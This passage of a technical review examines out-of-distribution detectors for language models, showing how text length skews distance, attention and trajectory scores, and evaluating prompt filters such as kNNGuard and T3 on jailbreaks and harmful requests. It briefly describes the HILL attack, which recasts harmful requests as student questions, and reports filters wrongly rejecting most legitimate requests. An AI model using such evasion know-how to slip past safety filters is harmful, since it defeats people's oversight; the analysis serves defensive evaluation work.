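Suppose the $T$ weights are equal and the vectors $v_j$ vary independently around a common mean with covariance $C$. The average $a$ then has covariance $C/T$, so it lies close to the common mean in a long text and can be far from it in a short one. Real attention is uneven, and the effect would be weak where nearly all the weight falls on one token. But there is evidence that length changes last-token states in practice. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's last hidden states become sparser as its input gets harder, and counts longer contexts as one kind of difficulty.

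Mean pooling is exactly the equal-weight case. If the reference texts all have $T_{\text{ref}}$ tokens and embeddings with $d$ coordinates, then under the same assumptions a new text of $T$ tokens has an average squared Mahalanobis distance of

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\left(\frac{C}{T_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-1}\frac{C}{T}\right) = d\,\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T}$$

If the reference texts are 300 tokens long, a 25-token text would have, on average, 12 times the squared distance of a familiar text, even if it came from the same source. If the lengths were swapped, the 300-token text would average a twelfth of the usual squared distance and look extremely familiar. Length can therefore raise or lower AUROC, depending on which dataset is the reference set.

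Unusually large hidden states have a different effect. In Qwen3-0.6B, Saghir measured an average hidden-state norm of about 485 but a maximum of about 6,745. In many language models, the first token has such a large state. One state of that size adds a vector of norm 270 to the mean over 25 tokens, but only 22 to the mean over 300. This shifts embeddings along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on text length, so texts could look unfamiliar because they are shorter or longer than the reference texts.

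Detectors that use attention weights directly have a more basic problem, because they often rely on the entropy of the weights, and its maximum grows with text length. Entropy is highest when a token attends equally to everything before it. At position $t$ the maximum is $\log t$, so the maximum of the average over a text of $T$ tokens is about $\log T - 1$. This is about 3.7 for a prompt of 103 tokens and about 4.8 for one of 331 tokens.

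### What the standard far-OOD scores can show

If every newsgroup post were longer than every film-review sentence, counting tokens would give an AUROC of 1.000. The near-perfect scores of frozen RoBERTa and LLaMA with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set could therefore come from length alone. Liu and colleagues mention length only to explain why, in training, they processed 16 film-review sentences at a time but only eight newsgroup posts.

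Other pairs show that length isn't the whole explanation. IMDB reviews are also long, but frozen RoBERTa accepted only 1.2% of them with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set. With SST-2 as the reference set, the OOD texts include TREC-10 questions, image captions and single sentences from a translation dataset, many of them about as short as a film-review sentence. Frozen LLaMA-7B with Mahalanobis distance accepted none of these texts, and length could hardly have separated them from the film reviews.

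These results still don't show that the detector responds to topic, because questions differ from review sentences in grammar and punctuation, and captions have their own style. The safest reading is that frozen embeddings separate kinds of text, and that topic, style, format and length each contribute an unknown amount.

IMDB against SST-2 is the most doubtful of the near-perfect results because the texts in the two datasets differ so much in length. RoBERTa also became worse at detecting IMDB reviews as Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning removed information about length, so length could account for much of the frozen model's success on this pair. If so, the fine-tuned model's apparent failure is partly due to lost sensitivity to length, which a sentiment classifier should ignore.

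### Detectors compared on texts of similar length

Saghir first posted this work in April 2026 as *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs: A Two-Pathway Framework*, and later rewrote and retitled it. The main experiments use frozen Qwen3-0.6B and four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar texts: ordinary and toxic messages to a chatbot, ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules), ordinary and hateful tweets, and ordinary and spam text messages. The reference sets contain only 200 to 250 familiar texts.

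To control for length, Saghir sorted the test texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each bin that contained both. With lengths matched this way, attention-based detectors in the April version averaged between 0.491 and 0.527 over the four tasks. The confidence score of the published safety filter WildGuard fell from 0.80 to 0.54.

For each task, the first row of the table gives the average token counts of familiar and unfamiliar texts, and the other rows give AUROC before and after matching. CED-1C compares distances between embeddings, Input-D²H measures how the tokens' hidden states spread out and drift between layers, and Input-TV measures how erratically a text's distance from the reference set changes from layer to layer. All three are adaptations of earlier detectors, so their results don't show how well the originals work. The trajectory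 score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine summary features of a text's path through the layers.

| Measure | Toxic messages | Jailbreaks | Hateful tweets | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, familiar / unfamiliar | 32 / 83 | 103 / 331 | 27 / 28 | 21 / 51 |
| CED-1C | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.890 → 0.828 |
| Input-D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
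| Input-TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Trajectory | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Token count alone has an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam. Input-D²H does no better than token count on either task before matching the groups by length, and it performs close to chance afterward. On hateful tweets, the two groups are equally long, so matching changes little. For the same reason, the original CED score's correlation of 0.97 with length on these tweets in the April version did not distort the result.

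Length can also hide a real signal. Matching messages by length raises Input-TV's result on spam from 0.528, which looks useless, to 0.805, presumably because spam is longer and longer messages get lower scores. An experimenter who checked for a length effect only when the raw result was high would miss this.

Zhang and colleagues found that raw likelihood detected spam better than the likelihood ratio did. Misspellings in the spam may not be the reason, because the spam messages were also longer, and longer messages have lower likelihoods. Spam would therefore look unfamiliar even with perfect spelling.

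Length can strongly affect nearest-neighbour distance even at layer 0, before any attention. On jailbreaks, this distance had an AUROC of 0.759 before length matching and 0.389 after, and its correlation with length was 0.66. The last token's vector at layer 0 depends only on which token it is, so such a strong correlation suggests that the length effect came from averaging over tokens. But averaging word vectors that vary independently would make long prompts look more familiar. Something else about long prompts must have raised their distances, and Saghir doesn't identify it.

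### Where distance survives matching

At the last layer, the same nearest-neighbour score reached 0.684 on jailbreaks in the length-matched test. It also rose from layer 0 to the last layer by 0.497 on spam and 0.192 on toxic messages, but fell by 0.055 on hateful tweets. The model's processing therefore creates most of the useful signal on three of the four tasks.

After matching, Mahalanobis distance in the last layer scores highest on spam, at 0.909, compared with 0.609 on toxic messages, 0.605 on jailbreaks and 0.569 on hateful tweets.

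Embedding distance also works on some changes of topic where length can't explain much of the result. With MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, it reached raw scores of 0.83 on unseen newsgroup topics and 0.81 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. Attention-based scores, which follow length closely, reached only 0.55 and 0.53 on the same texts, and they should have been higher if the groups had differed much in length. This indirect evidence suggests that the CLINC150 results for Qwen3 and other models are much less affected by length than the results on 20 Newsgroups and SST-2.

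### Trajectories and the two pathways

The nine trajectory features describe how the hidden states and the spread of the tokens change between layers, and how attention's contribution compares with that of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. On jailbreaks, distance computed from these features scored 0.850 after matching, compared with 0.605 for last-layer Mahalanobis distance. On spam, the last-layer distance scored higher, at 0.909 compared with 0.848.

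The April version gave trajectories an average of 0.721 over the four tasks, against 0.673 for the last layer. The trajectory average included 0.580 for toxic messages and 0.605 for hateful tweets, but the rewritten version gives 0.420 and 0.395. Each old figure and its replacement add up to exactly 1, so the earlier figures evidently came from reversing the direction of the score on those two tasks. Without OOD labels, there is no way to tell when to do this. With the same direction on all four tasks, the trajectory average is 0.628, below the last layer's 0.673 (assuming that the last layer's scores weren't reversed too).

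The advantage on jailbreaks is also less certain than 0.850 suggests, because Saghir chose the nine features using labelled examples from the same four tasks. Choosing features without the jailbreak labels lowered the score to 0.777. On a separate set of held-out jailbreaks, the confidence interval included 0.5. Using all 39 candidate features raised the time per text from 86 to 432 milliseconds in the April tests.

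The "two pathways" in the original title are a proposed explanation for why the best detector varies. Some unfamiliar texts have unusual vocabulary, so an embedding is enough to detect them. A jailbreak can use ordinary words to do something unusual, and Saghir argued that this affects how attention processes it. The April version tested the idea on 200 pairs of texts per task, replacing the output of attention or of the MLP for an unfamiliar text with the output for a familiar one. On jailbreaks, replacing the attention output changed the trajectory 1.61 times as much as replacing the MLP output. On hateful tweets the ratio was 0.78, so replacing the MLP output had the larger effect.

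Neither toxic messages nor spam showed a significant difference. In a separate measurement on hateful tweets, differences were larger in attention than in the MLP in 19 of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers, but in only 3 of Llama-3.2-1B's 16. The division between attention and MLP therefore depends on both the model and the measurement. The rewritten paper no longer has the framework as its main argument and concentrates on text length and on scores that rank texts backwards.

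Saghir also argued that length has only a limited effect on trajectories made from mean-pooled states, because adding one token changes each trajectory feature by at most

$$\frac{4KB}{T+1}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible length of a hidden state and $K$ limits how fast the feature can change. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Adding up the bound from 103 to 331 tokens, the average lengths of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, gives about $4.7KB$. But no two texts of any length can differ by more than $4KB$, so the bound rules out nothing for these groups. The measured correlation between trajectory distance and length, which was below 0.25, is better evidence.

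### kNNGuard on long prompts

The length of the reference texts affects a detector, as does the length of the test texts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, by Niccolò Ronchetti (2026), shows this for kNNGuard, which screens prompts using a language model's hidden states. The other detectors here are one-class, but kNNGuard stores 50 examples of prompts to allow and 50 of prompts to reject. It classifies a new prompt by which group it resembles more, so even a prompt far from both is allowed or rejected.

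The system adds an instruction to judge the prompt, then takes the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer, it standardises every coordinate using the stored examples, finds the 13 nearest examples by cosine distance, and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i/d_i}{\sum_{i} 1/d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to example $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example is one to reject and 0 if it is one to allow. The final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those that separate the stored groups better. A second branch does the same with embeddings from MiniLM.

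Ronchetti ran the hidden-state branch on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. When the stored examples had at most 256 tokens, the branch's average AUROC for detecting harmful content fell as inputs got longer, from 0.742 on inputs of at most 256 tokens to 0.682 on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens and 0.554 on longer ones. The next table shows AUROC on inputs over 1,000 tokens, averaged over tests with the two models.

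| Stored examples | Hidden states | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.554 | 0.785 |
| Short and long | 0.672 | 0.895 |
| Long | 0.722 | 0.894 |
| Long, with scoring by window | 0.828 | 0.853 |

Replacing the short examples with ones longer than 512 tokens recovers most of the loss. Mixing both lengths helps less, because the system then standardises with a mean and spread that fit neither group well. Long examples may also match long inputs in genre, for instance with more documents and fewer questions, so the improvement may not be entirely due to length.

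MiniLM happens to avoid most of this problem because it uses only the first 256 tokens, so it always compares short passages with short passages. Harmful content in this dataset tends to run through the whole prompt, so those tokens usually contain some of it. With long stored examples, MiniLM scores 0.894, higher than the hidden states of models with about 4 billion parameters score in any of these tests.

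Scoring by window addresses a different weakness of last-token states, which is that a few harmful sentences may leave little trace at the end of a long text. Since a decoder-only model computes a hidden state at every position anyway, Ronchetti reads the state at every 256th token, scores each one separately, and averages the two highest scores. This raised the hidden-state AUROC from 0.722 to 0.828. (The last row's sentence embeddings come from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, applied to separate passages of about 256 tokens.)

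Taking the highest scores reintroduces an effect of length, because longer texts have more windows that could score high. If each window of a harmless text independently has a 5% chance of a high score, the chance of at least two high scores rises from 1.4% with four windows to 36% with 25. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real windows overlap heavily, but the inputs in this test range from 1,000 to more than 6,000 tokens. The audit doesn't compare the lengths of harmful and harmless prompts within that range, so some of the gain could come from length.

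In a test of whether an answer agrees with a passage, the hidden-state AUROC fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones. Length and source varied together, since the short stored examples came from one collection of passages and the long ones from two others. Storing long examples raised the score only to 0.607, and adding windows lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes last in these inputs, so the hidden states at earlier positions can't reflect whether it is right.

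Matching text lengths poorly can also give worse results than not matching them at all. On passages of 257 to 1,000 tokens, using only short examples gave a score of 0.710 and using only long ones gave 0.649, while using a mixture of both gave 0.853.

### How to run a length-matched evaluation

The experimenter should first count tokens with the model's own tokenizer and compute the AUROC of token count alone. A text can be unfamiliar because it is too short or too long, so a useful second baseline is how far its length is from the typical length in the reference set. If either baseline's AUROC is close to the detector's, the detector's AUROC is weak evidence that the detector responds to content.

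Matching then works as in the following example. Suppose 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar texts fall into two bins:

| Length | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tokens | 10 | 90 |
| Over 50 tokens | 90 | 10 |

A detector that scores every short text 1 and every long text 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half. Drawing ten familiar and ten unfamiliar texts from each of the two length bins gives both groups the same mix of lengths, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A detector that used content would still have an AUROC above 0.50 within each bin.

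Ten bins would be more realistic than two. Because the draw is random, the experimenter should repeat it several times, test every detector on the same texts each time, and average the results. Lengths can still differ within a bin, so the experimenter should check token count again after matching to confirm that its AUROC is close to 0.5. The experimenter must fix the direction of every score before looking at the labels and keep it unchanged afterward.

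Matching the groups by length discards many texts, and the result applies only to lengths that both groups share. Only 30% of the messages remained in Saghir's trajectory test on spam. The April version kept 118 to 364 texts per task. With 118 texts, 59 in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05.

For 20 Newsgroups and SST-2, there may be too few texts of similar length to match. The alternative is to cut the newsgroup posts to the lengths of film-review sentences, in both the reference set and the test set. This takes little compute with a decoder-only model, because removing later tokens doesn't change the hidden states of earlier ones, so one pass over each post gives the embedding for every possible cut. The shortened posts may begin with a greeting or a quoted message, which the detector could recognise instead. Starting some fragments mid-post would test for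 that, though each would need its own pass through the model.

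## Familiar topics and wrong answers: what distance misses

Even after an experimenter controls for length, a distance score measures only how far a text lies from the reference set. A developer who wants a model to abstain, or decline requests it would handle badly, needs to predict errors. Distance can predict errors when a model has learned a narrow task from the reference texts themselves. In a general-purpose model it often doesn't, and wrong answers can even lie closer to the reference set than right ones.

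### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

A text can be unlike the reference set, which is what OOD means. Its subject can be rare in the model's pretraining data. A question can be unanswerable, because it rests on a false premise or asks for information the model can't reach. Or the model may simply answer it wrongly. These invented examples show how the four can diverge:

| Request | Reference set | Unlike the reference set | Rare in pretraining | Unanswerable | Answered wrongly |
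|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the first American in space? | Bank queries | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| What is my balance? (no access to accounts) | Bank queries | No | No | Yes | If the model gives a figure |
| A detail from a little-read Wikipedia page | Wikipedia questions | No | Probably | No | Often |
| The diet of an invented animal | Questions about real animals | No | Yes | Yes | Unless the model declines |

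In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 short questions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The questions were written from Wikipedia pages that contain the answers, yet the models answered between 86.5% and 93.4% of them wrongly. If the reference set came from the same collection, all the questions would be in-distribution. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would accept them all, and the user would get mostly wrong answers.

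The benchmark treats Wikipedia as a stand-in for what pretraining covered. That is a loose approximation, because a fact that appears once on one page may be in the pretraining data and still be very rare there. (All three models date from 2023, so the error rates say little about current models.)

### Mathematical problems

Mathematics is a hard case for embedding distance. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to both the questions and the answers. Questions that look alike can need very different mathematics. With SimCSE embeddings, "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?" but 0.83 with an expression that multiplies powers of $x$ and $y$.

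They also measured Mahalanobis distance between branches of MATH, a set of competition problems. With algebra as the reference set, precalculus problems had an AUROC of 0.508. With precalculus as the reference set, algebra problems had an AUROC of 0.851, as one would expect if algebra problems vary more widely than precalculus problems.

The answers cause a different difficulty, which Wang and colleagues call pattern collapse. Mathematical answers are short and use few symbols, so unrelated problems often have the same answer. For example, the sum 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Across seven kinds of mathematical task, the answers contained about 5,400 tokens on average but only 58 different ones. Translations of similar total length contained almost 2,000 different tokens. An embedding made from the answer's last-layer hidden states therefore contains little information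 about the kind of problem.

Their remedy is to follow the embedding through the layers. If two problems start far apart and end at nearly the same point, they must take different paths. At each layer $l$, the method averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens and computes the Mahalanobis distance $d_l$ from the reference answers at that layer. The trajectory volatility score, or TV Score, is the average change in this distance from one layer to the next:

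$$\text{TV}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|d_l(x)-d_{l-1}(x)\right|$$

Suppose one answer has distances of 10, 11, 12 and 13 at successive layers, and another has 10, 15, 8 and 13. Both start at 10 and end at 13, so a score based on the first or last distance can't separate them, but their TV Scores are 1 and about 5.7. The TV Score adds information only when the distance both rises and falls. If the distance only rises, the changes between layers simply add up to the last distance minus the first.

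Averaged over problems, the change in Llama 2 7B's embeddings between layers grows after about layer 20 and then shrinks again for familiar problems, but stays large for unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has mostly finished its reasoning on familiar problems by then, though the curves alone can't show that.

They also offer a theorem, but it is weaker support than the curves because it assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent and spread uniformly over an unbounded space. No such uniform distribution exists, and the layers are not independent, since each layer of a language model builds on the output of the one before.

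The main test uses Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL trained on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, so these models are not frozen. The far-OOD problems come from MATH and the near-OOD ones from five other sets of word problems. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Llama 2 7B, far | Llama 2 7B, near | GPT-2 XL, far | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
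| Mahalanobis, question | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis, answer | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

The gain is large, but its cause is less clear. The TV Score uses every layer while the static distances use only one, so a fairer control would average the same distances over all layers. The training split also has only 360 problems, far fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 2 7B embedding, which makes any Mahalanobis distance less reliable. Pattern collapse should matter less for models that write out their reasoning before answering. But when Wang and colleagues embedded full written solutions with SimCSE, the distances between branches of mathematics were as uneven as before, at 0.567 and 0.798 for the algebra and precalculus pair.

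For abstention, the more important test is whether the score correlates with correctness. With familiar and unfamiliar problems pooled, the TV Score's Spearman correlation with whether Llama 2 7B's output contained the correct answer was 0.147 in the far-OOD test and 0.158 in the near-OOD test, compared with 0.102 and 0.115 for distance between questions. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59 if half the answers are right, or 0.64 if a tenth are. The TV Score had an AUROC of 0.988 for telling which collection a problem came from.

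Both models probably got few answers right, which limits how large the correlation could be. The published coefficients also fit together badly. With a right-or-wrong label, Spearman's coefficient should be about 1.2 times Kendall's, but in the far-OOD test Kendall's is the larger, at 0.161. Either way the link to correctness is weak. (Saghir's trajectory features, which did well on jailbreak prompts, also follow a text through the layers, and nobody has tested them against wrong answers.)

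### Harmful requests as departures from safe text

*Trust The Typical* applies the same reasoning to safety. Its detector, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags whatever lies far from them, so it needs no harmful examples. The reference set is about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of ordinary requests to assistants.

T3 takes its embeddings from three smaller models built to embed text (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), not from a chat model's hidden states. It scales the embeddings to length 1 in each model's space and draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It then records whether the new text falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.

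For two more features, T3 reverses the procedure. It draws a ball around the new text that extends to that text's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test, then records whether any reference texts fall inside and what share of them do. Each of the three models provides four features, so each text gets 12 numbers. T3 turns these into a score with either a mixture of Gaussian distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single group.

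Because half the features depend on the other texts under test, the same prompt can get different scores in different batches. By the paper's theorem, the expected share of reference texts inside a safe prompt's ball is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of texts under test, so doubling the batch halves that share. If safe and harmful texts were scored in separate batches, part of the separation between them could come from differences in batch size or in how similar the texts within each batch were.

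The paper sets its threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts and reports the share of safe texts wrongly flagged. This is the reverse of FPR95 as defined for the bank's detector. With the support vector machine, the false alarm rate was between 2% and 19% on six collections of toxic text. It was 17% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but higher on five other such sets: 45% on JailbreakBench, 59% on HarmBench, 68% on MaliciousInstruct, and 88% on both BeaverTails and XSTest. A company that set T3 to catch 95% of requests like those in BeaverTails would reject nearly nine in ten legitimate requests.

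Genre may account for much of the good performance on toxic text. The harmful texts in these six collections are mostly online comments and tweets, while the safe texts in every test come from the held-out collection of requests to assistants. A detector that only distinguished tweets from requests would also score well. False alarms rise when the harmful texts are requests too, written in the same form as the safe ones. Running T3 on harmless tweets would show how much of its success is due to genre.

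The results in other languages have the same weakness. T3, trained only on English, kept an AUROC near 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. But foreign-language text is itself unlike an English reference set, as Feng and colleagues' test with Swahili showed. A test of T3 for multilingual use needs harmless prompts in each language.

Existing filters also compare better with T3 than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, but that is relative to a filter with a false-alarm rate of 75%. Google's Perspective API had a rate of 52% on the same test, so the reduction relative to Perspective is about 26-fold. Perspective also did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments (14% against 17%). On HarmBench, the small safety model LlamaGuard 3 had a rate of 36% when scored by its output probabilities, against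 59% for T3.

The distance-based baselines may also be weak. None of the nine in the main comparison exceeds an AUROC of 0.80 on toxic text, yet in the paper's illustration, plain Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944.

No method did much better than guessing on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which people preferred one to the other. The preferred responses served as the safe reference set, although some contained long lists of profanities. Their cosine similarity to the rejected responses was above 0.95. As with positive and negative film reviews, a difference in judgement can leave the embeddings almost unchanged. T3 did much better on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. It had an AUROC of 0.98 and 4.4% false alarms, so the disguise evidently didn't make those requests typical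 of the reference set.

Harm is also separate from all four meanings of "unfamiliar". A model may have been pretrained on plenty of text about malware and be able to write malware correctly. Declining a request for malware has nothing to do with whether the model would make a mistake.

### Distance as a predictor of wrong answers

The most direct evidence on errors comes from Agnimo and colleagues, who compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four tasks with the same three chat models. The RAGTruth task tests whether a response is faithful to a supplied text, and human annotators marked every unsupported span. PreciseWikiQA contains the short Wikipedia questions, while LongWiki requires long answers and measures how many of their claims Wikipedia supports. NonExistentRefusal tests whether the model says that it doesn't know of an invented thing.

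Unlike the Mahalanobis distances that screen prompts, theirs is computed from the model's response. It is how far the average of the response's hidden states lies from the averages for 1,000 other examples of the same task. They say such scores are best interpreted as signs of familiarity, not confidence.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. AUROC here is the chance that a bad response scores higher than a good one.

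| Estimator | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Robust distance, fewer coordinates | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
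| Perplexity and Mahalanobis combined | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Sequence probability is the probability the model gives to its whole response, and a low value indicates uncertainty. Claim-conditioned probability takes the most likely alternatives to each token and measures how much of their probability goes to ones that would contradict what the model wrote. Neither is reliable everywhere, and on RAGTruth both do worse than counting tokens. But Mahalanobis distance is at chance on one task and below chance on the other three, and it ranked among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

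Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response needn't look unusual, since the same model wrote it in the same way as its other responses. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.27, which means that unfaithful responses usually lie closer to the reference set than faithful ones.

Response length may well explain why distance scores below chance on RAGTruth. Averaging over tokens can make long texts look more familiar, so long responses should get lower distances. Long responses are also more often unfaithful: for Llama 2 13B, the share with an unsupported span rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Reversing the distance score would give 0.73, close to the 0.69 for response length. Length doesn't explain the result on LongWiki, where it is uninformative and distance still scores 0.40.

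On NonExistentRefusal, the problem may be the reference set. The models accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of their responses. If the reference responses do so about as often, most of them describe things that don't exist, and the distance would flag the rare response that correctly admits ignorance.

The combined score in the last row of the table gives the same results as perplexity alone on every task, which is suspicious. It ranks each response's perplexity and distance against the reference responses, then averages the two ranks, so adding a distance score this poor should change the results. They would stay the same if every test response were farther away than all the reference responses, because the test responses would then all get the same distance rank. This is quite likely with 1,000 reference responses and at least 4,096 coordinates. The covariance estimate is therefore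 probably poor, but that can't be the whole problem, because the robust version reduces the number of coordinates before measuring distance and hardly does better.

None of this tests whether a prompt's distance predicts errors. The closest evidence is a correlation of about 0.1 that Wang and colleagues found for mathematical questions, but their models were trained on the reference task.

### What averaging the tokens discards

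A small error in a long response may also barely change the average embedding. RAGTruth responses have about 194 tokens, and a single unsupported phrase makes a response count as unfaithful. If that phrase has five tokens and the rest of the response is normal, averaging reduces its effect on the embedding to about 3%.

*AP-OOD* gives a simple example in which averaging the token vectors removes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Each familiar text has two tokens, with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each unfamiliar text also has two tokens, but with vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). In both cases, the text's average is about (0, 0).

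To tell them apart, attention pooling learns a set of directions $w_j$ from the reference texts. For each one it computes a weighted average of the token vectors $z_s$, giving more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$:

$$\bar z_j = \sum_s a_{js} z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_{t} e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}}$$

The score sums the squared differences between $w_j^\top \bar z_j$ and the same quantity computed over all reference tokens together. In the example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the familiar text's tokens have products of 2 and −2 with $w$, and the 2 gets so much more weight that the pooled value is about 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens both have a product of 0, so the pooled value is 0. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and the score has the same form as Mahalanobis distance between averages.

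The main tests use PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model fine-tuned to summarize BBC news. It reads the whole input with an encoder and writes the output with a separate decoder. The OOD texts are other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With embeddings from the encoder, Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.7% of these texts at the threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles. The best earlier method accepted 27.8%, and attention pooling accepted 4.7%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are the closest to the reference set, Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% and attention pooling accepted 13%.

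The improvement seems to come from the weighting. With the same number of learned directions but $\beta = 0$, the detector accepted 58.6% of the OOD texts. The method needs no OOD texts for training, but *AP-OOD* used general web text as OOD examples when choosing $\beta$ and other settings.

Attention pooling has a much smaller advantage in other tests. For a model that translates English into French, it accepted 70% of OOD texts, compared with 77% for perplexity. On the decoder-only Pythia-160M, it accepted 56%, barely better than perplexity's 59%. Nobody has tried attention pooling on a large chat model's responses, where it might pick out a few odd tokens that an average hides. It would still measure only how unusual those tokens are, so it could miss a false date that looks as ordinary as a true one.

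### Declining requests outside a system's remit

A familiarity signal can be useful without predicting errors. The bank doesn't want its assistant to discuss space travel even if every answer would be right, and a company with several specialised models has to send each request to the right one. Distance from a reference set is useful in both cases because it measures how closely a request resembles the ones a system is meant to handle.

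This is also where distance works best. *Trust The Typical* reports that with mathematical problems as the reference set, nearly every method, including the baselines that had failed on harmful text, separated them almost perfectly from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. Requests just outside the intended scope are harder to detect, as the unseen banking intents showed.

Suppose the bank's assistant gets 1,000 requests, 900 of them about banking. Without a detector, it answers 90 of the banking requests and 20 of the other 100 wrongly. A perfect detector declines all 100 requests that aren't about banking but leaves the 90 wrong banking answers, so accuracy on the accepted requests rises only from 89% to 90%. To reduce the 90 errors, the bank needs a second check on the answers themselves, such as sequence probability, which had an AUROC of 0.71 on the short Wikipedia questions.

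Familiarity is a better guide to competence in a model trained for one narrow task. *AP-OOD* recounts an earlier finding that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. For that model, a text's distance from the BBC articles is a reasonable warning of a bad output. A developer can check whether distance predicts errors by letting the model answer a sample of the requests the detector would decline, then comparing its error rate on those with its error rate on accepted requests. If the two rates are about equal, the detector keeps the system to its intended topics but gives no warning of mistakes.
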